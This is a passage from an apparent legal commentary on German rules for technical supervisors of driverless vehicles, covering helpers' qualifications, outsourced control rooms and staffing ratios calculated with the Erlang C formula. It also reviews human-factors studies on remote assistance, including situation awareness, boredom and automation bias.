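A helper's experience does not have to be technical, so years spent driving a bus count as much as years spent repairing one. Oddly, a new aerospace graduate without such experience could lead a control room but not work there as a helper.

A helper who only talks to passengers needs no driving license. Section 14(2) does not require one for deactivating a vehicle either. A helper without a bus license may therefore stop a driverless bus but may not let it drive around a parked van.

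The draft that the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr published in February 2022 was much stricter. Helpers had to meet the requirements for maintenance managers: a master mechanic's certificate or an engineering qualification, training by the manufacturer, and proof of reliability. Bitkom's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Verkehr (BMDV)* (2022) proposed dropping only the certificate or engineering qualification. The association accepted a degree requirement for a supervisor "in a leading function", but not for the people who talk to passengers or release paths.

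Two committees of the Bundesrat then proposed competing versions. The economic committee wanted to require two years of experience and yearly training, but not a practical test or a license. It reported that at a meeting in March 2022, most participants from the states, the ministry and the KBA had no concerns about trained specialists taking over parts of the supervisor's work. The transport committee's stricter version became law. It is the better version because someone who may send a bus into the oncoming lane should first pass a test on handling faults.

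However, the transport committee's version also removed the reliability check for helpers. A keeper must submit a criminal-record certificate for the supervisor and for maintenance managers, but section 8(2) does not mention helpers. The committee gave no reason, so this may have been an oversight. The authority can still check helpers' reliability, since they must be "suitable" and section 8(3) lets it request further information about them.

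The public transport industry had originally wanted bus drivers to be able to serve as supervisors, not just as helpers. Rödl's *Innovationspapier zur automatisierten und fahrerlosen Personenbeförderung* (2021), which the law firm wrote for the transport companies' association VDV, proposed that a driving license and the manufacturer's training should be enough to qualify as a supervisor. It argued that bus drivers already know how a transit service runs, and that the operations manager and the maintenance staff supply the engineering knowledge.

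### One shift in a control room

Suppose a municipal company runs a small fleet of driverless minibuses that require a class D1 license. On the morning shift, one engineer leads four helpers.

| Person | Work during the shift | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (technical supervisor) | Guides the helpers, takes over difficult cases, judges whether a fault is a defect | Documents that each helper has passed the yearly training |
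| Two operators, former bus drivers | Investigate stops, release maneuvers | Write up why each minibus stopped and whether it had to |
| Passenger operator without a bus license | Talks to passengers, deactivates a minibus in an emergency | Notes calls, if the company wants this |
| Mobile helper with a bus license | Goes to stranded minibuses and drives them manually | Reports each manual trip, if the company wants this |

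At 7:40, a minibus stops behind a parked van. One of the operators checks and records why it stopped, sees that the oncoming lane is empty and releases the maneuver without needing the engineer to do anything.

At 9:15, another minibus reports a failed sensor and stops in a lay-by. The engineer looks at the fault codes and classifies the failure as a defect, so the minibus may not continue by itself. The passenger operator explains the delay to the people on board, and the mobile helper drives out to take the minibus to the depot. An operator writes up the stop, and the engineer checks the entry.

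Section 14(3) assigns the investigation of a stop to the supervisor, but this does not exclude helpers. The same subsection assigns manual driving after a defect to the supervisor, yet section 14(2) expressly allows helpers to drive manually. It would also make little sense to let an operator release a minibus from behind a van if the supervisor first had to investigate every such stop in person.

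The daily check before the service starts, which includes a test drive, is one of the keeper's maintenance duties rather than part of the helpers' work, so a helper may carry it out only with the stricter qualifications in section 13(2). The keeper must provide written instructions for manual driving and make sure the mobile helper follows them.

Section 14(3) requires a record of every investigation but does not specify who must write it. The data the keeper must store include the number and times of releases, but not the name of the person who gave them. A company with two operators should therefore give each a personal login, because it may otherwise be unable to tell later which of them gave a particular release.

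### Whether the engineer has to be there

The AFGBV does not specify whether the engineer must be in the control room while the helpers work, and the ministry did not discuss this in its explanatory memorandum. It wrote only that helpers allow the supervisor to perform individual duties better, and that the keeper, who has overall responsibility, should initiate their use. Those remarks concern the draft, in which every helper was at least a master mechanic or equally qualified.

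The transport committee was a little more specific, expecting helpers to carry out the tasks in section 1f(2) StVG "unter der Anleitung" (under the guidance) of a qualified supervisor. The supervisor can give that guidance by telephone, but only when reachable.

The definition in section 1d(3) StVG is stricter, because it requires the supervisor to be able to deactivate the vehicle and release maneuvers. An engineer at home could do both over a secure connection to the control room's system, but could do neither with only a telephone. The best reading is therefore that the engineer need not be in the control room but must be reachable at once and able to intervene personally. An authority that wants more certainty can attach a condition to the approval, for example that the engineer must answer an operator's call within a minute.

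There is no maximum number of helpers either. The transport committee wanted to make large fleets possible, so it presumably had more than two or three in mind. But if an engineer leads 40 operators and three of them have a difficult case at once, two have to wait or decide alone. The workload may also depend on how many vehicles they oversee together.

### Whose decision a helper's release is

Read literally, the definition in section 1d(3) covers every operator who can release maneuvers and deactivate vehicles. Each of them would then be a technical supervisor and need an engineering qualification, and section 14(2) of the ordinance would serve no purpose for the releases it expressly mentions. The ordinance cannot simply override the definition, because the definition is in an Act of parliament, which ranks above an ordinance.

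The conflict disappears if the operator acts on the supervisor's behalf. Section 14(2) lets supervisors use helpers to fulfill *their own* duties, so the duty to assess a maneuver remains the engineer's even when an operator carries it out. The rule on storing maintenance reports fits this reading. It refers to "the person responsible for the technical supervision", which suggests that several people can take part in the supervision while one is in charge.

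Section 1f(2) no. 1 requires that the data allow the *supervisor* to judge the situation, but at 7:40 the engineer never saw the pictures. A keeper can largely solve this problem by giving the engineer access to the same pictures and the power to overrule the operator. The engineer could then have judged the situation at any time, even though the operator did so in practice.

In 2022, Bitkom proposed a sentence stating that using helpers does not affect the responsibility of the keeper and the supervisor. The ordinance does not contain it. Its absence does not mean that responsibility passes to the helper, because the transport committee assumed that a supervisor would remain in charge. The sentence would still have been useful, especially for deciding who is liable for a helper's mistake.

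### Bitkom's proposal to allow a company

A limited company that runs driverless minibuses is their keeper but cannot be their technical supervisor. The ministry confirmed in its memorandum that a keeper can take on the role only if the keeper is a natural person.

In February 2026, Bitkom proposed allowing either an individual or a legal person, such as a company, to be the supervisor. A company's employees would carry out the various duties in its name. This would require changes to section 1d(3) StVG and to sections 13(6) and 14 AFGBV. The Act of May 2026 kept the requirement that the supervisor be a natural person.

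Bitkom mainly argues that focusing on one person is inefficient for fleets, because different tasks require different skills and an organization can distribute them more flexibly. It also objects that the ordinance requires formal degrees for operational support tasks. The 2022 draft did, but section 14(2) has not required them since the AFGBV took effect. The company in the example can already divide the work among a bus driver, a passenger operator and an engineer.

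The argument is stronger for staff changes. A control room that operates around the clock needs several supervisors, and the keeper must notify the authority of each new one and submit three documents about that person. If the company were the supervisor, an engineer's resignation would not change who held the role. But Bitkom's paper also recommends a simpler way to reduce this paperwork: authorities could retrieve the driving register entries themselves.

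Bitkom also cites the United Kingdom's "No User in Charge Operator", an organization that oversees vehicles in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving. It also cites the SAE's standard and a 2023 document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, both of which divide remote assistance into dealing with vehicles and dealing with people. The British model supports the proposal directly, but the two industry documents support only a division of labor, which German law already permits.

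### Why the law should still name a person

Because the technical supervisor must be a natural person, responsibility is easy to trace. If a minibus blocks a fire station, the authority can find out which engineer was in charge and ask what that engineer knew. If a company held the role, responsibility might be spread across several people, with the night team relying on the day team and both relying on a manual.

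It also makes competence easy to check. The tests in section 14(1) rely on an engineer's diploma, driving license and record of traffic offenses, so they would not work for a company, which has none of these. Adding "or legal" before "person" in section 13(6), as Bitkom suggests, would therefore not be enough. Parliament or the ministry would have to develop new tests, for example of how the company trains its operators, covers its shifts and deals with errors. Britain licenses its operators partly for this reason.

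The company, however, decides how many operators work at night and how good the software is, and it may ignore a named engineer who complains about either. It would be unfair to blame the engineer alone for the resulting failures. German law already addresses part of this problem by requiring the keeper to provide staff and equipment, a duty that applies to a company even though it cannot be the supervisor.

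The law could combine the two models by allowing a licensed company to hold the role if it named a qualified engineer for every shift. The company would be responsible for staffing and equipment, and the authority would still know whom to call. Bitkom's proposal does not rule this out, but it does not require a named person, and without that requirement the current rule is preferable.

### Contracting out the control room

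Small keepers may not want their own control room. For example, two towns that each run a few driverless minibuses might hire the same service provider, whose engineer and operators work in a third town.

Section 13(6) requires each town to appoint a suitable natural person, who need not be the town's employee. Both towns can appoint the provider's engineer, but not the provider itself, so a contract that only promises "technical supervision as a service" is not enough. Each town must also appoint the engineer by name.

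The engineer must have completed the manufacturer's training for the minibuses in both towns. The provider's operators can work as helpers, but each town must consent to their use on its minibuses.

The towns remain keepers and keep their duties even when they outsource the work. They still answer for staff and equipment, even if the provider owns the control room, and must report a new engineer to the authority. The duty to report is the easiest to breach by accident. If the provider replaces its engineer on Monday and tells the towns on Friday, neither town can have notified the authority in time. Neither town has appointed the new engineer, so both fleets have also been running without a properly appointed supervisor for most of the week. The contract should therefore prohibit such a change without the towns' prior agreement. It should also give them access to the training records and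 require the provider to have a second engineer, already appointed by both towns, to take over if the first falls ill.

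## How many vehicles one person may oversee

German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per technical supervisor, either in the StVG or in the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV). An engineer may oversee five minibuses or fifty, as long as the engineer can perform the supervisor's duties for each one. The lawful number therefore depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help, how long each request takes to handle and how long a vehicle can safely wait.

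### What the government and the 2021 hearing contributed

The StVG defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate "this vehicle" and release maneuvers for it. One person can meet that definition for many vehicles, just as one company can be the keeper of many, although a strict reader might take the singular wording to mean that each vehicle needs its own supervisor.

In its explanatory memorandum, the Bundesregierung wrote that one supervisor's responsibility for several vehicles should not be ruled out in principle, provided that the performance of the duties is assured "im Einzelfall" (in the individual case). In the preceding sentence, it wrote that the supervisor must be ready at any time to deactivate a vehicle or release a maneuver when the vehicle sends a request. "Ready" must mean able to turn to a request soon enough for the situation. If it meant immediately available,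 nobody could oversee a second vehicle, because a supervisor who is assessing one shuttle's maneuver isn't immediately available for another's.

The words "im Einzelfall" still mean that the supervisor must meet the test in each case, not just on average. Suppose 95 of 100 requests get an immediate answer, and in the other five a shuttle full of passengers waits ten minutes. The average wait is 30 seconds, but the supervisor has failed the test five times.

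The ordinance provides for keepers to run fleets. Section 7(3) AFGBV lets the authority approve an operating area jointly for several vehicles of identical construction, but it does not link the number of vehicles to the number of supervisors.

At the Bundestag hearing in May 2021, Arno Klare, a Social Democratic member, doubted that supervision could work on a large scale. He pointed out that 750 air traffic controllers had managed 11,000 flights on 4 July 2019, the busiest day in the air up to then. Berlin alone had 1.3 million registered cars, and Klare could not imagine how many supervisors the city would need if a third of them drove autonomously. Walter Eichendorf, who criticised the bill for not defining the supervisor's tasks, declined to discuss a ratio. That was reasonable, because the workload per vehicle depends on those tasks.

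### How the duties limit the number

Deactivation and release must be possible at any time, which requires an available supervisor as well as a working radio link. A keeper can fail this requirement even with a perfect connection if the only supervisor is always busy with another vehicle.

A release takes more of a supervisor's time than a deactivation. Deactivation needs one command, so a supervisor can interrupt other work for it if the console shows the alarm on top of everything else. A release requires the supervisor to study the scene, which nobody can do properly for two streets at once. Releases and conversations with passengers will therefore limit the size of a supervisor's fleet long before deactivation does.

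A supervisor who must act "without delay" does not breach that duty if the delay is unavoidable. For example, the supervisor is not to blame if one shuttle waits behind a parked van while he or she is talking to the passengers of another that is smoking. But the keeper has its own duty to provide enough staff, and a keeper that puts one person in charge of a hundred shuttles can foresee that some will wait too long.

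The authority can turn these general duties into a specific limit on vehicles per person. Section 9(5) AFGBV lets it attach conditions to the operating-area approval at any time if they are necessary to ensure that the requirements for approval, including suitable staff, are met. For example, it could limit a keeper to 20 vehicles per person on duty for the first six months and relax the limit if the service runs smoothly. The KBA has a similar power over the vehicle's operating permit under section 4(2), so it could set a limit for one model throughout Germany.

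Local conditions are useful because a quiet industrial estate and a crowded old town can have different limits. But if an operating area crosses a state border, each state's authority decides for its own territory after hearing the other. A shuttle line could end up needing more staff on one side of the border than on the other.

If a keeper breaches such a condition, section 10(1) no. 1 requires the authority to revoke the approval only if the breach can endanger people or the safety and flow of traffic. A keeper who exceeds the limit by one vehicle on empty roads on a Sunday morning would probably keep the approval, but one who does so every weekday at rush hour might lose it.

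### A worked example with 50 shuttles

Call centers calculate their staffing with the Erlang C formula. It also works for a control room, with shuttles in place of callers. All the figures in the following example are invented.

If a company runs 50 shuttles and each sends one request every two hours, the fleet sends 25 requests an hour. If each request keeps a person busy for three minutes, including the time to record why the shuttle stopped, an hour's requests take 75 minutes to handle. This is a load of 1.25, meaning that 1.25 people are busy on average.

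Each hour brings 75 minutes of work, 15 more than one person can do, so with one person the line of waiting shuttles keeps growing. Two people have 120 minutes for the same work, but a shuttle may still have to wait because requests come at random, and three may arrive together after ten minutes with none.

The formula gives the chance *P* that a request has to wait, for a load *a* and *c* people on duty:

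P = A ÷ (A + B)

A = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

B = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (c − 1)!

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3. With two people, A is about 2.08 and B is 2.25. P is therefore about 0.48, which means almost half of all requests have to wait.

The average wait, counting requests answered immediately as zero, is P times the length of a request, divided by c − a. For two people, that is 0.48 × 3 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.9 minutes. Adding a third person reduces it to about 16 seconds.

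The average wait of 16 seconds with three people on duty can mislead, because about 84 percent of the shuttles don't wait at all and the others wait 1.7 minutes on average. About one request in twenty waits for more than two minutes, or roughly one an hour in this fleet. Because the government's test applies to the individual case, the keeper should plan for these long waits and have urgent alarms answered first.

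The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the shuttles send twice as many requests during the morning rush, the load rises to 2.5. With three people, the average wait then grows to more than four minutes if the rush lasts long enough. A fourth person would reduce it to about 38 seconds. Even at the normal request rate, if one of the three takes a lunch break or spends half an hour on the phone with the fire brigade, the remaining two can handle requests only with an average wait of nearly two minutes.

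### Why larger control rooms need fewer people per vehicle

If the fleet grows to 500 shuttles, the load rises tenfold to 12.5. Ten control rooms of three people each would need 30 staff, while a single control room would need 16, with an average wait of about 14 seconds.

| Shuttles | People on duty | Shuttles per person on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 48% | 1.9 minutes |
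| 50 | 3 | 17 | 16% | 16 seconds |
| 500 | 16 | 31 | 26% | 14 seconds |
| 500 | 20 | 25 | 4% | Under 1 second |

Random peaks and lulls partly cancel out in a large fleet, so the typical fluctuation in the load grows only with the square root of the load. For 50 shuttles the fluctuation is about 1.1 people, almost as much as the load itself. For 500 it is about 3.5 people, little more than a quarter of the load. A control room for 50 shuttles therefore has to keep more than half of its capacity in reserve, compared with only about a fifth for 500.

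The savings are possible only if anyone on duty can respond to any shuttle, and the rules on manufacturer training and driving licenses can prevent this. If the 500 shuttles came from ten manufacturers and each person had trained with only one, the company would again have ten small groups and need 30 people. It can avoid this by buying from fewer manufacturers or paying for more courses.

A fixed ratio in the law would be a poor substitute for this calculation because the wait also depends on fleet size. With 25 shuttles per person, the wait is nearly two minutes in the small fleet and less than a second in the large one. To protect passengers and traffic, the authority should therefore set a maximum response time, for example one minute for 95 percent of requests and ten seconds for every emergency call. It should also require the keeper to log when each request arrives, because the data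 listed in section 1g StVG include the times of releases but not expressly those of requests.

The same arithmetic gives a rough answer to Klare. A third of Berlin's cars is about 430,000. If one in twenty is on the road at a given moment and each needs as much help as the hypothetical shuttles, about 540 supervisors would be busy at once. That would require a large but conceivable control room. Klare's comparison with air traffic control overstates the difficulty because a supervisor does not have to guide every trip. However, the estimate of 540 may be too low, because private cars all over Berlin might need help more often than shuttles on a few known routes.

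### When many vehicles call at once

Erlang C assumes that requests from different shuttles are independent of one another. A burst water main, a demonstration or a faulty software update violates this assumption because it stops many vehicles for the same reason.

Every vehicle that loses its radio link stops and needs an investigation before it drives on, so a mobile network failure can leave many vehicles waiting at once. If a failure stops 30 shuttles in a fleet of 50, three people who spend three minutes on each shuttle need half an hour after the network returns to get them all moving again.

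In the fleet of 500, the same failure stops 300 shuttles. Sixteen people need almost an hour to deal with them, twice as long as the small control room, even though they answer ordinary requests slightly faster. Pooling lets the large company handle randomly timed requests with fewer people per vehicle, but a failure that stops many vehicles at once then takes longer to clear.

Keeping enough people on duty for the worst day would cost too much. The keeper can instead have off-duty staff on call, connect the vehicles through two mobile networks, or spread a software update over several days. It can also design the console so that one person can investigate a common cause once and confirm it for each shuttle. Section 14(3) AFGBV does not prohibit using the same finding about the network for 30 shuttles. The supervisor would still have to check that the street is clear before each shuttle drives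 on.

Before approving a large fleet, an authority could ask the keeper to calculate the waits that such a failure would cause, because a staffing plan with only average waits would not show them.

### From seats to staff

In a control room that runs around the clock, each seat must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year. An employee with a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours. After 30 days of leave, ten public holidays and eight days of illness and training, about 1,700 working hours remain, so staffing one seat takes about five people. The numbers of days off are again invented, but different assumptions rarely change the result by more than one person.

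| | 50 shuttles | 500 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 3 | 16 |
| Employees | 16 | 83 |
| Shuttles per person on duty | 17 | 31 |
| Shuttles per employee | 3 | 6 |

A company that advertises "one person for 17 vehicles" may therefore employ one person for every three vehicles. Both numbers are correct, but only the second shows what the service costs. A third ratio, one supervisor for 50 vehicles, can be even more confusing. If one engineer leads two helpers, the engineer is the only technical supervisor and is legally responsible for all 50 shuttles, although three people do the work.

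A qualified supervisor has to be reachable at once whenever a shuttle is driving, so a service that never closes needs about five engineers to cover the shifts, even if helpers answer almost all the requests. Being on call at home could reduce the engineers' hours in the control room, but one engineer cannot be on call every night of the year.

This disadvantages small fleets most. A town with a single shuttle that runs day and night needs about five drivers, or about five supervisors if the shuttle is driverless. A fleet of 50 shuttles needs about 258 drivers, or 16 people in the control room if the shuttles are driverless. Leaving aside mechanics and the mobile helpers who go to stranded vehicles, Barbara Lenz's hope of large staff savings is therefore justified for large fleets, and Andreas Wagner's doubts are justified for very small ones.

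A town can reduce the cost by running its shuttle only during the day or by sharing a control room with its neighbors. It must still keep a supervisor on duty during quiet hours of service, because the supervisor must be able to intervene even if no shuttle has needed help all night.

In 2021 the German government evidently expected that few staff would be needed. It estimated that the new rules would cost commercial keepers and applicants for operating areas about 7 million euros a year in staff. At an assumed 80,000 euros per employee, this would pay for fewer than 90 people. Even if none of them did maintenance or paperwork, they could fill only about 17 supervisor posts around the clock.

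### One supervisor on site during trials

None of these savings are available in a trial. Section 16(3) AFGBV requires the keeper to present a development plan that explains how a technical supervisor on site will monitor the autonomous vehicle at all times. Someone on site must also be able to override the driving system. One person can hardly do both for two shuttles on different streets, so in practice each vehicle needs its own supervisor. Fifty shuttles on trial around the clock would need about 258 people, as many as with ordinary drivers.

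The government justified the stricter supervision of test vehicles as a trade for giving developers more room to drive, since these vehicles don't need an approved operating area. It also specified that the override must work on site, not from a distance, which makes sense for a vehicle that has not yet been shown to detect its own limits.

The rule requires the supervisor to be "vor Ort" (on site), which does not necessarily mean on board. A supervisor could plausibly follow an empty delivery vehicle in an escort car if the override works from there. This is easy to arrange at walking pace, but at 50 km/h in city traffic another car could get between the two vehicles, and the supervisor might lose sight of the road ahead.

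A developer can still use a trial to prepare for a larger fleet. The plan must provide for data on the number and timing of released maneuvers, which helps to estimate how often a vehicle will later need a person. The KBA may use trial data to develop the rules further. A company could also have a control room answer the vehicle's requests while the on-site supervisor only watches, and measure how long each answer takes. It would need to interpret the results with some caution, because the on-site supervisor may step in before the vehicle sends a request.

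### What the KBA may waive since May 2026

The Act of 12 May 2026 changed the exceptions that the KBA can grant for trials. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), adopted on 26 March, replaced one item in section 16(5) AFGBV with two new ones. The KBA may now waive:

- sections 1a and 1e StVG, which contain the technical requirements for automated and autonomous vehicles;
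- the AFGBV, except for section 15 on data storage and section 16 on trials;
- the general vehicle construction and licensing rules, the *Straßenverkehrs-Zulassungs-Ordnung*.

The Act also simplified the description of a trial. The old wording referred to testing vehicle systems or parts and their stages of development. The new wording covers testing or developing automated and autonomous driving functions. This better fits a company that wants to test a complete robotaxi.

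These exceptions can help a developer considerably. Section 1e StVG requires a vehicle to be able to propose a way around an obstacle such as a parked van. An early prototype may be unable to do this, but the supervisor on site can drive it past. The KBA could also waive the engineering qualification in section 14 AFGBV, so far as it applies to trials at all, and let an experienced test driver act as supervisor.

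However, the KBA cannot waive the on-site supervisor. Section 16 requires one, and the new list of exceptions expressly excludes that section. Parliament also wrote the requirement into section 1i StVG in 2021, and that section is not on the list either. The amendment therefore gives developers more freedom in building and equipping a test vehicle but does not let them replace its on-site supervisor with a control room.

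Bitkom has called for trials with no staff on board. Its best argument is that developers need to practice this last step before regular service. If a staff member always accompanies the vehicle, developers can't find out whether the control room can handle a stranded shuttle alone, how passengers react to a voice over a loudspeaker, or whether three people can oversee 50 vehicles.

The existing rules allow part of this practice, but only once a vehicle has its operating permit. Regular service can then begin with a temporary ban on passengers and goods, so the shuttles drive empty while the control room supervises them remotely under real conditions. The experience would be most useful to developers before they apply for the permit.

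Removing the on-site supervisor from every trial would go too far, because a trial permit also covers software that has barely been tested on public roads. A stepwise rule would be better. The KBA could allow remote supervision once a vehicle has driven a set distance on the same streets without its on-site supervisor having to prevent an accident. At first, the vehicle would carry no passengers and each remote supervisor would oversee only one vehicle. The developer could then gradually increase the number of vehicles per person as long as response times stayed short.

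Such a rule would require a change to section 16 AFGBV and probably to section 1i StVG. An ordinance might be enough, because the government's 2021 bill authorized the ministry to make exceptions to the Act's requirements for trials. But it is doubtful that this power covers a safeguard that parliament made a condition of every trial, so an Act would be the safer way to change it.

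## What studies and operating fleets show about the workload

German law does not set the number of vehicles per supervisor, so keepers and authorities need evidence about how long requests take to handle and how well people cope when several arrive together. DLR's *On the road to autonomous driving* (2022) listed the number of vehicles one person can oversee among the fundamental questions its researchers still had to answer. The evidence so far comes from simulators, older research on other jobs and a few company figures. It suggests that one person can look after several vehicles but does not establish how many.

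### How long a request takes

*Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (2021) describes a control-room screen for driverless shuttles that Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl designed at the DLR and asked experts to judge. An expert review can reveal that a screen is confusing, but not how quickly people work with it.

*Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) turned the design into a seven-screen workplace and measured the speed. All 34 participants had a degree or technician's certificate in a subject that the AFGBV accepts. They were 23 to 31 years old, and 62 percent had experience monitoring technical systems such as aircraft or pumps.

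Each participant dealt with three situations. In one, a shuttle had stopped at a puddle because it could not interpret the reflected buildings, and the participant had to release the shuttle. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant marked a path through the oncoming lane. In the third, the road was closed, and the participant chose a new route.

| Request | Average time to accept it | Average time to resolve it |
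|---|---|---|
| Release the shuttle at the puddle | 6 to 7 seconds | 29 to 34 seconds |
| Mark a path around the parked vehicle | 6 to 8 seconds | 47 to 54 seconds |
| Choose a new route | About 6 seconds | 45 to 54 seconds |

The ranges reflect different amounts of distraction. In some trials, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. This task represented other work, such as responding to a second vehicle that needed help.

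The distraction did not slow the participants' reaction to a new request. They took about seven seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version of the distraction than with the easier one, but not significantly longer than with no distraction. Practice probably explains the lack of a significant difference, because every participant did the undistracted trials first. The experiment may therefore understate how much a second task slows people down.

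All these times are well below the three minutes per request in the earlier staffing example. If a request took one minute, the 50 shuttles there would create 25 minutes of work an hour instead of 75. But the participants knew the three situations from their training, and they did not have to write up why the shuttle had stopped, calm a passenger or wait for a bus to pass. One minute is therefore a poor estimate for a whole shift, though it is reasonable for a familiar case when the supervisor has nothing else to do.

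### Regaining an overview of a scene nobody was watching

A driver who meets a parked van has already been watching the street, while a supervisor first sees the street when the alarm sounds. The supervisor at first lacks what psychologists call *situation awareness*. In the usual model, a person perceives the things in a scene, then understands what they mean together, then predicts what will happen next. For the supervisor, this could mean spotting a cyclist, realizing that the cyclist wants to pass the shuttle, and expecting the cyclist to be alongside when the shuttle pulls out.

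*Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert et al., 2021) describes this delay as one of the main problems of the new role. It draws on older studies rather than a new experiment. In one, people in automated cars needed 5 to 8 seconds to perceive a traffic scene and more than 20 to understand how other road users were behaving. In another, on autonomous off-road driving, remote operators needed between 29 and more than 162 seconds, depending on the problem.

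Dix and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h would travel 1.35 kilometers during the longest delay, 162 seconds. The German supervisor's vehicle is normally standing still when a release is due, so their other example fits better. While the supervisor is still working out what is happening at a roadworks site, a line of cars forms behind the shuttle and their drivers become impatient. The shuttle therefore loses time, and the scene becomes harder to judge.

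Even with enough time, a supervisor can also misjudge what a camera image shows. In a 1980 experiment cited by Dix and colleagues, drivers' estimates of an oncoming car's speed ranged from 50 percent too low to 13 percent too high. If a supervisor estimates 25 km/h for a car doing 50, the car will arrive in half the expected time. The drivers were looking at a real road, so the errors could be larger or smaller on a screen. Displaying the measured speed of approaching cars on the console would be a simple remedy.

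The DLR experiment gives more direct evidence, but only from questionnaires. On a scale from −5 to 13, participants rated their own situation awareness at about 7.6 without distraction and 6.0 with the harder digit task. They felt less sure of the scene when they had something else to remember, but the ratings don't measure whether they overlooked anything, since people who have overlooked a cyclist may still feel well informed.

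Better displays can help. For the dissertation *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, completed at Chemnitz in July 2026, Schrank tested a screen that highlights relevant road users. The highlighting significantly reduced collisions and mental workload, and it helped most in poor visibility. Different camera angles had no major effect. The collision data are stronger evidence than the questionnaires because they show what happened to the simulated vehicle.

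Alerts that supervisors can feel may also be useful. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared on-screen signals with touch signals for operators monitoring ground vehicles and aircraft. Touch signals, with or without a visual signal, improved the operators' self-rated awareness and did not increase their workload. German law would allow touch signals, since the vehicle may alert the supervisor in any perceptible way. The result is weaker evidence of how well a supervisor would then judge a parked van, because noticing a hazard is only the first step in that task.

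### Quiet hours followed by a burst

A supervisor may have nothing to do for an hour and then receive four requests within a minute. Dix and colleagues warned about this pattern, citing a theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do. According to the theory, someone who is already busy copes better with an extra task than someone who is bored. Night shifts would add to the problem, because studies of other shift workers have found more errors and lower alertness at night.

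In 2016, two trains collided on a single-track line at Bad Aibling in Bavaria after a train controller was distracted by a game on his phone. Twelve people died. Schrank and colleagues mentioned the case as a warning about distraction. A driverless shuttle, however, must avoid collisions by itself and normally waits in a safe place until the supervisor answers. A distracted supervisor is therefore more likely to leave passengers stranded, or to rush the next decision, than to cause a crash by doing nothing.

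The experiments provide almost no evidence about boredom. In the DLR study, a request arrived after 25 seconds of automated driving, and the session lasted about two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires. Participants expected every request and had no time to lose interest. Boredom is a plausible problem for technical supervisors and is well supported by research on other jobs, but researchers still need to measure it in this one. A useful experiment would put people in a quiet control room for a full night shift and then stop five shuttles at once.

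Until someone does this, keepers have to rely on ordinary precautions, such as rotating staff between the console and other work or holding short practice alarms on quiet nights. Giving supervisors more vehicles would also keep them busier, but it would make the bursts larger.

### Several vehicles asking at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested directly what happens when requests coincide. Their 23 participants guided simulated vehicles through roadworks on a three-lane road. Between one and four vehicles asked for help at the same moment, and the participant had 120 seconds to deal with them all. The participants used three methods:

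- choosing one of several paths that the vehicle suggested;
- clicking on points for the vehicle to follow;
- drawing a path by dragging the mouse.

Perceived workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. As the number of requests rose, participants also missed more of them, and vehicles waited longer for attention. The input method affected workload about as much as the number of requests. Workload was 6.1 for choosing a suggested path, 8.0 for clicking on points and 9.7 for drawing. With four vehicles, participants missed far more requests when drawing than when using the other methods.

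Choosing a suggested path is very similar to releasing a maneuver the vehicle has proposed, and clicking on points is one way of specifying a maneuver. A German keeper whose vehicles usually make good proposals should therefore need fewer supervisors than one whose vehicles often leave the supervisor to find the path, even if both fleets send the same number of requests.

When several vehicles needed help, participants in the experiment spent about 30 percent of the time looking at a second vehicle while they guided the first. They hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, so a supervisor could easily miss an urgent alarm that appears only as a line in such a list. One participant asked for a display that would switch to the most urgent case automatically.

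Colley and colleagues suggested that one to three simultaneous requests might be an appropriate range. This limits requests rather than fleet size, since someone who oversees 30 vehicles may rarely have three requests at once. Colley and colleagues also reported that participants were most satisfied with two requests, but one request scored better (−0.86) than two (0.47) on their scale, where lower scores are better.

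Even the range of one to three is probably optimistic for real work. The participants were 24 years old on average, played video games for almost 13 hours a week and were "alert and refreshed", according to Colley and colleagues. The experiment had no radio delay or passengers, and participants did not have to remember the history of one vehicle's fault while talking to the people in another.

Stewart Birrell, who directs Coventry University's transport research center, said its researchers had found that five vehicles per operator were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Operators found clear messages helpful, but too many became distracting. The figure suits a job in which one person watches several vehicles. A German supervisor need not watch vehicles that are driving normally, so five is not an upper limit for that role. It would be a more useful guide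 for a keeper who chooses to have staff follow every camera.

### Approving the vehicle's proposal too readily

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion *automation bias*. If the paths a shuttle proposes around a parked van are safe 95 times out of 100, a supervisor who approves every proposal without looking will be right 95 times and make no mistakes on most days. The supervisor will also approve the five unsafe paths, so the release fails as a safety check in those cases.

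Approving maneuvers without checking them is the most important of the human problems for the German model, because the law relies on the supervisor to refuse unsafe ones. The two experiments with timed requests are least informative about this problem. In the DLR study, the puddle was always harmless, so a participant who released the shuttle without looking would always have been correct. In the study by Colley and colleagues, at least one of the suggested paths was always suitable. They acknowledged that a real system could recommend a poor path and asked who would be liable if it did.

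The short times in these experiments are therefore hard to interpret. Participants who took half a minute to give a release may have judged the scene efficiently, or they may have learned that the answer was always yes. The collisions in Schrank's studies show that people can guide a vehicle into another road user when they cannot see well, but poor visibility is a different cause from excessive trust.

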